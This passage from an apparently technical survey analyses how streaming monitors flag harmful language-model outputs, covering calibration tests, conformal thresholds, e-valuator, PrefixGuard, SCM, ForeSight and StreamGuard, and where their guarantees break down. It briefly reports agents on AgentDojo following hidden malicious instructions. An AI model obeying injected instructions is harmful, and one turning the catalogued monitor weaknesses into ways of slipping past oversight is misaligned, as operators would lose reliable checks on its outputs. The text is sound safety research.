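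$$\bar f-\bar y=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m(f_i-y_i),$$

the mean forecast minus the frequency of harm. Sequential calibration requires it to be zero on average at every threshold. A positive value means that alarms exaggerate the risk. For the window monitor it is 27% minus 18.75%, or about 8 percentage points, which is 2.4 times the standard error expected from a calibrated monitor with 160 alarms.

An alarm rule can be more complicated than a single threshold. For example, *Detection Is Not Early Warning* considers monitors that raise an alarm only after several high scores in a row. The comparison remains valid for any rule that uses only the text and forecasts so far, as long as the evaluator records the forecast when the rule triggers the alarm.

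An average over all alarms can hide errors that cancel out, so it helps to check early and late alarms separately. For the window monitor, this would show that the forecast is too high only for alarms at the second position, which would help a developer trace the error to the monitor's lack of memory.

A monitor whose alarms are calibrated can still miss most of the harm, so the results need to include its power.

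#### Too few alarms

This test is harder to apply to harmful outputs than to sports because harmful outputs are rare. In nearly every basketball game, one team's forecast chance of winning reaches 95% before the end. With 36 harmful outputs in 1,000, a calibrated monitor reaches 95% on at most 38 of the 1,000. Collecting as many first crossings of 95% as Pipping-Gamón and Wyner had for the NBA would take nearly 230,000 outputs. With 50 alarms and a mean forecast of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the test could detect only forecasts that greatly overstate the risk.

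Low thresholds produce more alarms, and they are the relevant thresholds for an operator who starts expensive checks at a risk of 5%. At high thresholds, where alarms are rarer, the evaluator can replace each single outcome with the average of 16 rollouts from the prefix that triggered the alarm. If all 50 prefixes had a true risk near 60%, this would reduce the margin of error from 14 points to between 3 and 4. It would help less if the risk varied widely between prefixes, because the sample would still contain only 50 prefixes.

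#### Outputs that aren't independent

One risky prompt can trigger several alarms, so the margin of error has to be calculated by resampling whole prompts. Results at different thresholds aren't independent either, because they include largely the same harmful outputs.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner addressed a version of this problem in which each game involves two teams. Within each season, they drew a random weight for each team and weighted each game by the product of its two teams' weights. The same method suits a test set that combines jailbreak templates with harmful requests, since two outputs can share a template, a request or both. In simulations based on the real schedules, their peak test had a false positive rate of at most 4.4%, against a nominal rate of 5%. The leagues they studied have about 30 teams each, though, and a test set with five templates would give much less reliable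 intervals.

#### Paths seen only at checkpoints

A monitor that runs once per sentence can miss a brief peak within the sentence. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner simulated 50,000 calibrated paths and discarded more and more of the updates. Extreme peaks became rarer, so the peak test became less likely to detect a fault. An evaluator who stores only every fiftieth forecast may therefore find few harmless outputs with a forecast above 50%, even if many exceeded 50% at some point on their full paths.

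The first-crossing test is valid whatever the spacing between forecasts, because a calibrated path stays calibrated when some of its forecasts are removed. But the result applies only to the spacing tested. A noisy monitor has more chances to cross the threshold by accident if it runs after every token than if it runs after every sentence, so the forecasts that trigger its alarms may be well calibrated at one spacing and too high at the other. The evaluator should therefore test the monitor at exactly the positions where it can raise an alarm in use.

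## What do alarm thresholds with error guarantees promise?

An operator can limit false alarms without calibrated forecasts. Suppose a monitor gives a suspicion score after every sentence and raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a threshold. The operator collects outputs that a judge has labelled harmless, runs the monitor on each one to the end and records the highest score. If the threshold is above 99% of these highest scores, the monitor should raise false alarms on about 1% of future harmless outputs, as long as they resemble the ones collected. Researchers call the collection a *calibration set*, although choosing a threshold on it does not turn the scores into probabilities.

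Setting the threshold on each output's highest score solves the problem of repeated checking, because it limits the false-alarm rate for the whole output rather than at each check. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check would flag 40% of harmless outputs after ten independent checks and 64% after twenty.

Calibrated scores can't replace this step. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a task that succeeds about 1% of the time. A calibrated verifier gives 99% of the attempts a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. An operator who wants false alarms on at most 1% of the successes might flag every attempt with a predicted chance of 1% or less. This rule would flag about half of the successes, because about half come from the attempts given a 0.5% chance.

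### Limits that hold on average

*Conformal risk control* is the simpler of two methods that Schirmer and colleagues apply to language models. Let the calibration set contain $n$ harmless outputs, of which $k$ would raise an alarm at some threshold. To keep the false-alarm rate below a limit $\alpha$, the method takes the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The formula follows from a ranking argument. If a new harmless output comes from the same source as the $n$ old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top $k+1$, which has probability $(k+1)/(n+1)$. With 199 harmless outputs and a limit of 5%, $k$ can be at most 9. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 outputs, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest score in the set.

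This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, so the true false-alarm rate for a particular set can exceed the limit. With 99 outputs and a limit of 1%, the true rate is above 1% for 37% of possible sets and above 3% for 5%.

### Limits that hold for nearly every calibration set

An operator who will use one threshold for months may want a stronger guarantee than a low false-alarm rate on average. The stronger guarantee keeps the rate below $\alpha$ for all but a small share $\delta$ (often 5%) of possible calibration sets.

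Consider the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all harmless outputs exceed at some point. A threshold at the highest score in the calibration set is too low only if every output in the set stayed below that score. For independent outputs this has a probability of $(1-\alpha)^n$. Requiring it to be at most $\delta$ gives the minimum size of the calibration set:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

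| False-alarm limit | Harmless outputs needed, average guarantee | Harmless outputs needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The formula predates the monitoring of language models. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives it for classifiers in general. With a smaller calibration set, no finite threshold qualifies. Sadhuka and colleagues' algorithm then sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm and therefore stays within the limit.

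A larger calibration set allows a lower threshold. A threshold that produces $k$ false alarms on the set qualifies if a monitor whose true false-alarm rate is $\alpha$ would produce $k$ or fewer with probability at most $\delta$. With 1,000 harmless outputs, a 1% limit ($\alpha = 0.01$) and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), this rule allows 4 false alarms on the calibration set, whereas conformal risk control allows 9.

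Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly different calculation, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also works for losses between 0 and 1. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, write out a bound of this type. If the observed false-alarm rate is $\hat r$, one candidate for the upper limit $b$ on the true rate is the solution above $\hat r$ of

$$\hat r\ln\frac{\hat r}{b}+(1-\hat r)\ln\frac{1-\hat r}{1-b}=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

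The other candidate comes from the binomial distribution, with $\delta$ divided by $e\approx2.72$. The bound is the smaller of the two candidates. In the example with 1,000 outputs, it allows 3 false alarms instead of 4. When the set contains no false alarms, the displayed equation gives the same minimum sizes as the table.

Guaranteeing the false-alarm limit with confidence requires a higher threshold, which reduces the monitor's power to detect harmful outputs. With 299 outputs and the threshold at the highest score, the average false-alarm rate is only one in 300, a third of the limit.

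#### Limits on missed harm

The same methods can limit the share of harmful outputs that raise no alarm, but the operator then needs harmful outputs for the calibration set, and these are scarce. Limiting misses to 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 harmful outputs. To find that many, a judge would have to label about 1,600 outputs at a base rate of 3.6%, or about 59,000 at 0.1%.

Schirmer and colleagues set such limits for errors in mathematical solutions and stayed within them, though strict limits on misses led to many false alarms. They write that e-valuator, Sadhuka and colleagues' method, can limit only false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues note that one could swap the roles of success and failure, although the test would then clear outputs instead of flagging them.

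An operator may care more about how much harm remains among the outputs that reach users. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studies the corresponding problem for models that withhold unreliable answers. If a share $\mu$ of all answers is wrong, and at most a share $\alpha$ of the released answers may be wrong, the model has to withhold at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of all answers. By the same formula, even a perfect monitor would have to stop at least 2.6% of all outputs to reduce the share that is harmful from 3.6% to 1% among those released.

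### E-valuator and the weight of evidence

A threshold on the latest score ignores the scores before it, yet several moderately high scores in a row may be stronger evidence than one very high score. E-valuator combines the whole series. Sadhuka and colleagues developed it to detect agents that will fail at their tasks, and suggest harmful outputs as a further application. For harm, it would compare how likely the scores so far are in harmful and in harmless outputs:

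$$M_t=\frac{p(s_1,\dots,s_t\mid\text{harmful})}{p(s_1,\dots,s_t\mid\text{harmless})}.$$

Suppose a monitor gives a high or low score after each sentence. The chance of a high score is 50% in harmful outputs and 10% in harmless ones, independent of earlier scores. Each high score then multiplies the likelihood ratio by $0.5/0.1=5$, and each low score multiplies it by $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$. The ratio starts at 1, so it reaches 125 if the first three scores are high.

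In harmless outputs the ratio stays the same on average, because $0.1\times5+0.9\times0.56$ is 1. This makes it a martingale in those outputs, though not in harmful ones, where it tends to rise. The ratio is the standard example of an *e-process*, a series that is never negative and never exceeds some martingale with a starting value of 1.

*Ville's inequality* limits how often such a series can become large:

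$$P(M_t\text{ ever reaches }1/\alpha\mid\text{harmless})\le\alpha.$$

In the betting argument for forecast paths, a \$1 bet whose value follows the ratio is fair when the output is harmless, so it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching \$100. An alarm at a ratio of 100 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, however long the output is. If the ratio is exact, the operator can choose the threshold without a calibration set.

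Many other series satisfy the inequality, including one that stays at 1 and never detects anything. Sadhuka and colleagues chose the ratio because its expected logarithm grows fastest in the cases the monitor should catch.

#### From the ratio to a risk

By Bayes' rule, $M_t$ equals the odds of harm given the scores divided by the odds before any scores arrived. With a base rate $\pi$ and a risk forecast $f_t$ based on the scores so far,

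$$\frac{f_t}{1-f_t}=M_t\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

At a base rate of 3.6%, the prior odds are about 0.037. A ratio of 100 raises them to 3.7, which is a risk of about 79%. An alarm at that ratio is thus the same as an alarm at a forecast of 79%, and the 1% limit agrees with the false-alarm benchmark for calibrated forecast paths. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same ratio means a risk of only 9%.

The exact ratio is unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it. At each step, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from all the scores so far, convert its forecast to odds and divide by the prior odds. Because Ville's inequality may not hold for estimated ratios, they fit the regressions on only half of the labelled data and use the other half to set the threshold, based on the highest ratio that each successful run reaches. The threshold's guarantee holds even if the estimates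 are poor, although the monitor will then catch few failures.

### Does the history of scores help?

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six datasets of questions and mathematical problems. The verifiers were language models that scored each step, and they were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. The researchers used 20% of the data for calibration and repeated each experiment with 50 random splits. These are their results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a false-alarm limit of 40%:

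| Signal | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score | Success probability below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio | Variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio (e-valuator) | Calibration set | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score | Calibration set | 12% | 36% |

Both methods that set their threshold on the calibration set kept false alarms within the limit, and e-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the score threshold. But the score threshold also had a lower false-alarm rate, less than a third of the limit. The verifier on HotpotQA stated its probabilities as text, so many runs probably shared the same lowest score, which would have kept any score threshold from coming closer to the limit. E-valuator's ratio takes more distinct values, so its threshold can be set more finely. This advantage is separate from extracting more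 evidence.

E-valuator also stopped failures earlier than the alternatives did. On the MATH dataset, with a limit of 30%, it took 5.5 steps on average, while they took at least 6.8. In another test on MATH, stopping doubtful solutions early saved 16% of the tokens and kept 86% of the model's original accuracy.

Schirmer and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared single thresholds, set by conformal risk control and by the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, with two versions of e-valuator, one that took its threshold from the calibration set and one that took it directly from Ville's inequality. All four methods used the same scores and calibration data.

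On MATH, they monitored Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and a small Mistral model, which solved 26%. A process reward model scored each step. The version of e-valuator with the calibrated threshold had about the same power as the Hoeffding–Bentkus threshold, and conformal risk control had somewhat more power than Hoeffding–Bentkus. The single thresholds caught errors about halfway through a solution, much earlier than e-valuator did.

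The Ville version had the most power at strict limits, but on the Mistral model it exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. No other method exceeded a limit. Sadhuka and colleagues saw similar breaches on several datasets when they tested an existing variant of Ville's inequality for comparison, and attributed them to errors in the estimated ratios. An operator should therefore treat $1/\alpha$ as a valid threshold only when the ratio is exact.

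Schirmer and colleagues also tested two datasets of harmful text. On FineHarm, with a guard trained on that dataset to score every token, the single thresholds had the highest power, close to 100%. The other dataset contained conversations in which people tried to provoke an Anthropic model into harmful answers. Llama Guard, which was not trained for unfinished conversations, scored these. E-valuator with the calibrated threshold had the highest power there, though it stayed below 80%. The single thresholds raised alarms earlier on both datasets.

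The two sets of experiments are consistent if earlier scores help more when individual scores are less reliable. On FineHarm, one score can be enough to decide whether to raise an alarm, so earlier scores add little, and e-valuator has to use part of its data to estimate ratios. Combining several scores helps when each is weak, as with the verifiers of Sadhuka and colleagues or Llama Guard on the conversations. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the datasets being compared also differ in other ways.

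#### A guarantee for useless signals

No method of setting a threshold can make up for an uninformative signal. All four monitors lost much of their power when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the reward model's scores with the lowest token probability in each step, the low-compute signal that missed about half of the errors. Signals based on the full distribution over possible next tokens did no better. A monitor that flagged 1% of outputs at random would satisfy a 1% false-alarm limit, so a reported guarantee is of little use unless the monitor's power is reported too.

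### Measuring how early an alarm comes

Schirmer and colleagues measure *detection delay*, the share of an output's steps that the monitor reads before its alarm. They average it over only the harmful outputs that the monitor catches, so a monitor that catches more can look slower. Suppose one monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful outputs, each at the halfway point, and a second catches the same 60 at the same point plus 20 more at 90% of their length. The first has an average delay of 50% and the second 60%, although the second is just as fast on the outputs that both catch. This effect may explain part of e-valuator's longer delay on the conversations, where it caught more harmful outputs. It can't explain e-valuator's longer delay on FineHarm, where the single thresholds also had higher power.

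*Lead* avoids this problem. It is the share of the output still to come when the alarm sounds, averaged over all harmful outputs, counting those the monitor misses as zero. The first monitor's lead is 30% and the second's is 32%.

#### PrefixGuard on four agent benchmarks

Huang and colleagues, who are not the ProbGuard team, use lead to evaluate PrefixGuard, which warns that an AI agent is about to fail. After each action, a small recurrent network updates a summary of the run and estimates the chance of failure within the next $H$ steps. The researchers trained a separate network for each $H$, using only each run's final success or failure as its label. To limit false alarms to 10%, they set each threshold on successful calibration runs with the same ranking rule as conformal risk control.

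The benchmarks cover web browsing (WebArena), customer service (τ²-Bench), tasks that require specialized skills (SkillsBench) and command-line work (TerminalBench). An alarm counts only if it comes before the last step. The table gives averages over three training runs for the shortest horizon and for failure at any later time.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Power | Lead | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
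| WebArena | 3 steps | 51% | 4% | 7.4% |
| WebArena | Any time | 66% | 40% | 9.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | 99.7% | 17% | 12.3% |
| τ²-Bench | Any time | 88% | 55% | 10.8% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 74% | 6% | 9.0% |
| SkillsBench | Any time | 70% | 56% | 10.1% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96% | 22% | 9.5% |
| TerminalBench | Any time | 88% | 62% | 10.9% |

A longer horizon gave earlier warnings on every benchmark but often reduced power, because the network had to learn from many steps that were still far from the failure. On WebArena, however, it increased power.

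Choosing a monitor by power alone would have led to the wrong choice. A simple method that looks for unusual counts of actions caught every failure on three of the benchmarks, but its lead was only 4% to 8%, which left an operator little of the run to save.

PrefixGuard also ranked risky prefixes better than the other methods in all 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. When the researchers asked a large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for the chance of failure within three steps, it did much worse. Its AUPRC was 0.11 on a sample of 200 TerminalBench prefixes, compared with 0.56 for PrefixGuard on the full test set.

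#### Were the limits broken?

On τ²-Bench, the false-alarm rate exceeded the 10% limit for all six horizons in all three training runs, with averages between 10.8% and 13.1%. These 18 results share the same calibration and test runs, so one unlucky split could have caused them all. Each set contains 718 successful runs, so chance differences between the two sets would typically move the measured rate by about 1.6 percentage points. The highest average is therefore about two standard deviations above the limit, and most of the others are within one and a half.

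The chance variation is probably larger than this estimate, because the successful runs come from at most 392 different tasks and runs of the same task tend to be similar. The ranking rule guarantees 10% only on average over calibration sets, so a rate of 11% or 12% on one split is consistent with that guarantee. An operator who can't accept such an overshoot needs the high-probability version.

### How many alarms are right?

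A false-alarm limit applies to harmless outputs, but an operator who receives an alarm wants to know how likely the output is to be harmful. With power $w$, false-alarm rate $a$ and base rate $\pi$, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{w\pi}{w\pi+a(1-\pi)}.$$

If 36 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, a monitor with 80% power and a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 29 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 75% of its alarms are right. If only one output in 1,000 is harmful, the same monitor with the same guarantee raises 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones over 100,000 outputs, so only about 7% of its alarms are right.

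| False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right, 3.6% base rate | Alarms that are right, 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 75% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 44% |

The table assumes 80% power throughout, which overstates the monitor's performance at strict limits, because a higher threshold catches fewer harmful outputs. At a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.08% for half of its alarms to be correct. Guaranteeing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,700 harmless calibration outputs.

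PrefixGuard's results look better than they would for rare harm because failures are common in its benchmarks. About a third of the test runs on τ²-Bench failed, and about 80% of PrefixGuard's alarms at the three-step horizon were correct. With the same power and false-alarm rate but a base rate of 3.6%, only 23% of alarms would be correct.

Precision is also an average over all alarms. An output that scores just above the threshold is usually less risky than one far above it, but the alarm alone doesn't distinguish them. An operator choosing between stopping an output and sending it to a resource-intensive check needs a risk estimate for each alarm. E-valuator's ratio can supply one if someone has tested its calibration.

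One advantage of the false-alarm limit over a risk forecast is that it still holds when harmful requests become more common, as long as harmless outputs stay the same. If harmful requests became three times as common, forecasts based on the old base rate would be too low.

#### High AUROC and no detections

Monitors that rank outputs well can still miss many of the cases they are meant to catch when the false-alarm limit is low. Gao examined probes and monitors that combine probes with other evidence. Two of the combined monitors had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93, but they caught 64% and 72% of their target cases when thresholds were set for a 5% false-alarm limit.

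A more extreme result came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads data containing hidden malicious instructions. One probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.92 whether the agent would follow them, but at the 5% limit it detected none of 38 cases in which the agent did. AUROC averages over all pairs of outputs, while the threshold for a strict limit depends on the few harmless outputs with the highest scores. If these score as high as the harmful ones, the threshold has to be above both.

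### When new outputs don't resemble the calibration set

Every guarantee here assumes that future harmless outputs resemble those in the calibration set. Conformal risk control needs them to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new outputs is equally likely. The high-probability limit also requires the outputs to be independent, as Gao points out, so ten answers to the same prompt don't count as ten separate outputs.

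To address this, Gao treats each task as one case and uses the highest score over all its safe attempts. On AgentDojo, the agent attempted each task ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the monitor. This makes the limit stricter and can leave very few cases. On a benchmark of web tasks, only 23 independent calibration cases remained. A 10% limit on false alarms requires 29 cases and a 5% limit requires 59, so Gao set no threshold and didn't count the absence of false alarms as a success.

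AgentDojo's 100 calibration cases were enough to set a threshold that should have kept the false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. In the test, the main probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that this many would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases, which came from different user tasks, must have differed from the calibration cases. PrefixGuard's rates stayed much closer to the limit, but every task in its test set also appeared in training, so its performance on new tasks is unknown.

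Kotte found a similar problem with thresholds for withholding answers. Thresholds set on one dataset missed their target in 14 of 16 cases when applied to another dataset where errors were more common than the target allowed. Changes in traffic can therefore invalidate a guarantee even if the monitor and the threshold stay the same.

#### Harmless according to whom?

The judge decides which outputs enter the calibration set, so its errors affect the threshold. Suppose the judge misses 5.6% of harmful outputs, as CalibEval did in the ProbGuard study. At a base rate of 3.6%, about 2 in every 1,000 outputs labelled harmless are then harmful, and they probably have high scores. With 1,000 calibration outputs and a 1% limit, the high-probability method allows 4 false alarms, and these 2 outputs could account for half of them. The threshold would then be higher than necessary, and the monitor would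 miss more harm. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) confirms that label errors can make such thresholds too cautious and offers a correction that lowers them.

The opposite error, in which the judge marks harmless outputs as harmful because they look suspicious, is more dangerous. It removes those outputs from the calibration set, and the monitor may give them high scores too. CalibEval wrongly marked 5.8% of harmless outputs as harmful. If those outputs also had the highest monitor scores, a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 1% would raise alarms on nearly 7% of truly harmless outputs. This is the worst case, but a monitor trained on the same judge's labels could come close to it.

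Some guarantees apply to a guard model's own risk score rather than to an independent judge's verdict. C-SafeGen monitors an answer claim by claim and rewrites the claims that a guard model flags as risky. Kang and colleagues prove a limit on that guard model's risk score for the finished answer. If the guard model doesn't detect some kind of harm, an answer can contain that harm and still satisfy the limit.

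## How early can streaming monitors foresee a harmful response?

Several monitors raise alarms within the first fifth of a harmful answer, and one makes its prediction after a single token. These results don't necessarily show foresight, because the text may already contain harm when the alarm comes, or the monitor may be reacting to the prompt. The monitor may also have learned that answers opening with a refusal usually stay harmless, which is a real forecast but one that a program searching for stock phrases could also make.

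### Alarms after 18% of a response

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a streaming content monitor (SCM) that scores every token as it arrives. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains 29,082 responses, 44% of them harmful. A language model marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. Li and colleagues then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful, and all other words as harmless. Schirmer and colleagues later used FineHarm to test alarm thresholds.

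SCM is a language model with two added output layers. One scores each token, and the other scores the finished response. If $c_{\text{resp}}$ is the score of the response and $c_{\max}$ the highest score of any token in it, training also maximizes the logarithm of

$$1-c_{\text{resp}}(1-c_{\max}).$$

This term penalizes the model for calling a response harmful without finding a harmful token in it. In use, SCM relies only on the token scores and stops the response after a set number of tokens have scored above a threshold. With that number set to four, the largest version caught 97.2% of harmful responses and raised false alarms on 2.3% of harmless ones, for an F1 of 97.5% averaged over the two classes. Its alarms came 18% of the way through the response on average, with about half in the first 10% and over 80% in the first 30%.

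Most of these alarms probably detect harm that the model has already written. Harmful responses in FineHarm average 416 words, about a third of which are labeled harmful. Li and colleagues found that those words are spread roughly evenly throughout the response. The first 18% of a typical harmful response is therefore 75 words long, with about 25 of them labeled harmful. A detector that perfectly recognized existing harm, without forecasting any, could stop most harmful responses at least as early as SCM does.

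A monitor could also exploit shortcuts in the data. Nearly all the harmful responses (12,677 of 12,837) answer harmful prompts, so a rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would catch 99% of them before the model wrote anything. That rule would also flag 37% of the harmless responses. SCM's false-alarm rate is much lower, which shows that it uses the response text too. But before the final filtering, about 40% of the harmful responses came from one uncensored Llama model, which supplied none of the harmless ones, so a monitor could learn to recognize that model's style from the first few words of a response.

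### Classifiers trained on finished answers

Many guard models are trained on complete responses but often run on incomplete ones. To measure how much this hurts performance, Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on FineHarm's complete responses, then tested them on complete responses and on prefixes of increasing length.

| Classifier | Harm caught, complete text | False alarms, complete text | Harm caught, prefixes | False alarms, prefixes |
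|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.0% | 3.1% | 96.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 94.5% | 3.2% | 90.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.3% | 1.9% | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 6.7% | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| SCM-7B | – | – | 97.2% | 2.3% |

The classifiers mostly kept catching harm but raised many more false alarms. One reason is that they were never trained on text that breaks off mid-sentence. They had learned to recognize harmless answers from complete text, including any warning or refusal that comes late. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are also almost exactly what flagging every harmful prompt would give (99% and 37%). This may be a coincidence, but a classifier with little text to judge could well rely on the prompt instead.

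Repeated checking is another reason, because a harmless response in FineHarm averages 216 words, which gave the classifier more than 200 chances to raise a false alarm instead of one. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning the score threshold and the number of high-scoring tokens needed for an alarm. But the two largest Qwen classifiers and ModernBERT ended up with the strictest settings available, ten tokens above 0.9, so even stricter settings might have narrowed their gap to SCM.

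Mishra and colleagues avoided the effect of repeated checking by evaluating each prefix length separately. On the complete answers in their corpus, the best classifier, a fine-tuned Llama Guard, had an AUPRC of 0.885 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.93). At the chosen threshold, it caught 88% of the harmful answers, and 75% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The other four classifiers had AUPRCs between 0.65 and 0.71.

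The classifiers came close to the AUPRC they reached on full answers after reading about a third of the answer, and four of them made most of their improvement over the prompt alone within the first 10%. This suggests that a guard built for complete text can rank unfinished answers usefully without new training. The corpus doesn't mark where harm begins, so it's unclear how much the classifiers were predicting harm rather than detecting harm already in the text. Mishra and colleagues also didn't run a monitor from start to finish, so the number of harmless answers it would stop is unknown.

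#### One threshold at every length

Mishra and colleagues chose each classifier's threshold on complete answers and kept it for all prefixes. This can make a classifier seem unable to detect harm early, even if it already ranks harmful answers above harmless ones. Suppose harmful answers score 0.4 after a tenth of their length and 0.9 at the end, while harmless ones score 0.1 and 0.2 at the same points. The ranking is perfect both times, but a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the harmful answers at the early point and all of them at the end.

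Llama Guard, by contrast, flagged almost every case when it saw only the prompt and used the threshold chosen for complete answers. A new threshold wouldn't have helped at that stage, because its ranking of cases from the prompt alone was little better than chance. Mishra and colleagues note that the fixed threshold may understate how well the other classifiers could decide early.

A fixed threshold makes sense for calibrated forecasts, since a 50% risk warrants the same action after 20 tokens as after 200. An operator could recalibrate the scores separately at each length and then apply one risk threshold throughout. Few early forecasts might reach that threshold, but that would be correct if the response could still end either safely or harmfully. Choosing a new threshold at each length for the best F1 would be riskier, because that procedure doesn't limit the false alarms that accumulate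 across checks.

### Opening refusals and the first token

Mishra and colleagues illustrate early prediction with two answers to a request for a way into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. One begins "I can't help with" and the other "Sure! Here is how". Their judge assessed whether a response complied with a malicious intent, which is almost clear from these openings alone. Much of the signal in the first tenth of an answer may come from such phrases, although they didn't test how well a search for refusal phrases would do.

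An opening refusal or warning doesn't always mean that the rest of the response is harmless, however. One FineHarm response condemns hacking into someone's email and then lists the steps. Another says poaching is illegal, then continues with "However" and gives a guide for poachers. A monitor that relies on the opening would give such responses a low risk at first. Whether that forecast is too low depends on how often responses with the same opening become harmful.

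*ForeSight* forecasts harm from the model's internal state just after the first token, the earliest possible point within an answer. For each layer, a linear classifier picks out the activations most useful for predicting harm. The method then groups activations that rise and fall together, averages each group and passes the averages to a small neural network. On one benchmark this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 and raised accuracy.

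Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answered prompts from five benchmarks, and three language models judged each complete answer. ForeSight's F1 ranged from 64% to 79% for Llama and from 72% to 83% for Qwen, and it outperformed the other methods tested in nine of the ten settings.

ForeSight does forecast, because a single token can't contain a harmful procedure. But some of its test sets contain almost no harm. The reported accuracy and F1 for Qwen on the HarmEval benchmark imply 94 test answers, only one of them harmful. ForeSight flagged that answer and one harmless answer, for an F1 of 83%. If it had missed the harmful answer, its F1 would have been below 50%. On CatQA, the figures imply that it flagged one of three harmful answers. The Llama results are more informative, because that model gave harmful answers far more often.

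It is also unclear what ForeSight adds beyond the prompt and the first token. The internal state after the first token carries information about the whole prompt. The classifier did worse on the state just before that token, which the researchers take as evidence that the token adds information. But they trained the classifier only on the later state, and it might have done as well on the earlier one if retrained on it. The researchers also report that ForeSight flagged some harmless answers because the prompt was sensitive.

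The comparison with visible text is also inconclusive. The researchers trained a small text classifier, RoBERTa, on the first ten tokens of each answer. In six of the ten settings, its scores exactly match those of a classifier that labels every answer harmless. This suggests that its training failed, so its results are weak evidence of how much the opening words reveal. The researchers used the other text-based guards without retraining them. According to the paper, these guards received the prompt as well as the first ten tokens, but the printed instructions describe the input as only the start of the answer.

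In a further experiment, the researchers took 25 prompts to which Llama had given harmful answers and sampled new first tokens when ForeSight rated the original as risky. They found a low-risk token in 21 cases, and 17 of the new answers were safe. The first token may therefore strongly influence whether an answer is harmful. But the experiment had no comparison group in which the model simply tried again, so some of these answers might have been safe anyway.

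### Monitors trained on what comes next

Kavumba and colleagues compare their StreamGuard, a monitor trained to forecast harm, with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was trained to detect it. StreamGuard learned from the average harmfulness of sampled continuations. Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each token as safe, controversial or unsafe, and its training labels change where the text becomes harmful. Both monitors raise an alarm after two unsafe predictions in a row.

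The timing test used 813 harmful responses in which Qwen3Guard's developers had marked the first harmful sentence. An alarm counted as on time if it came before the end of that sentence.

| Monitor (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard missed fewer responses than the other monitor, but both raised between 97% and 98% of their alarms on time. The test can't show much about foresight, because an alarm on the last word of the harmful sentence counts as on time. In 91% of the responses, the harmful sentence was also the first one, so there was no earlier text to predict it from.

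StreamGuard's advantage didn't come from flagging responses indiscriminately, since the two monitors had nearly the same false-alarm rates (4.5% and 4.6%) on harmless responses that superficially resemble harmful ones. Across six benchmarks of harmful and harmless responses, StreamGuard had an average F1 of 81.9% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 80.4%. The version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete responses scored 83.6%, so reading token by token lowers F1 by a few points even for monitors built to do it.

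An experiment with the training targets gives better evidence that StreamGuard learned to forecast. A monitor trained using only Llama 3 8B's sampled continuations flagged 93.8% of the harmful responses on time, compared with 85.9% for one trained using only Qwen2.5 7B's. The monitors had learned different risks because the continuations came from different models.

#### Harm within 16 tokens

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for subtle harm, such as bad advice in a friendly tone. Its central component is a linear probe that forecasts whether harm will begin within 16 tokens. If the harmful passage starts at token $o$, the label at token $t$ is 1 when $0\le o-t\le16$ and 0 otherwise. A second probe looks for signs of a safe, supportive answer, and a third compares the current state with the state after the prompt. AERIC combines the three scores into $g_t$ and smooths them:

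$$m_t=0.3\,g_t+0.7\,m_{t-1}.$$

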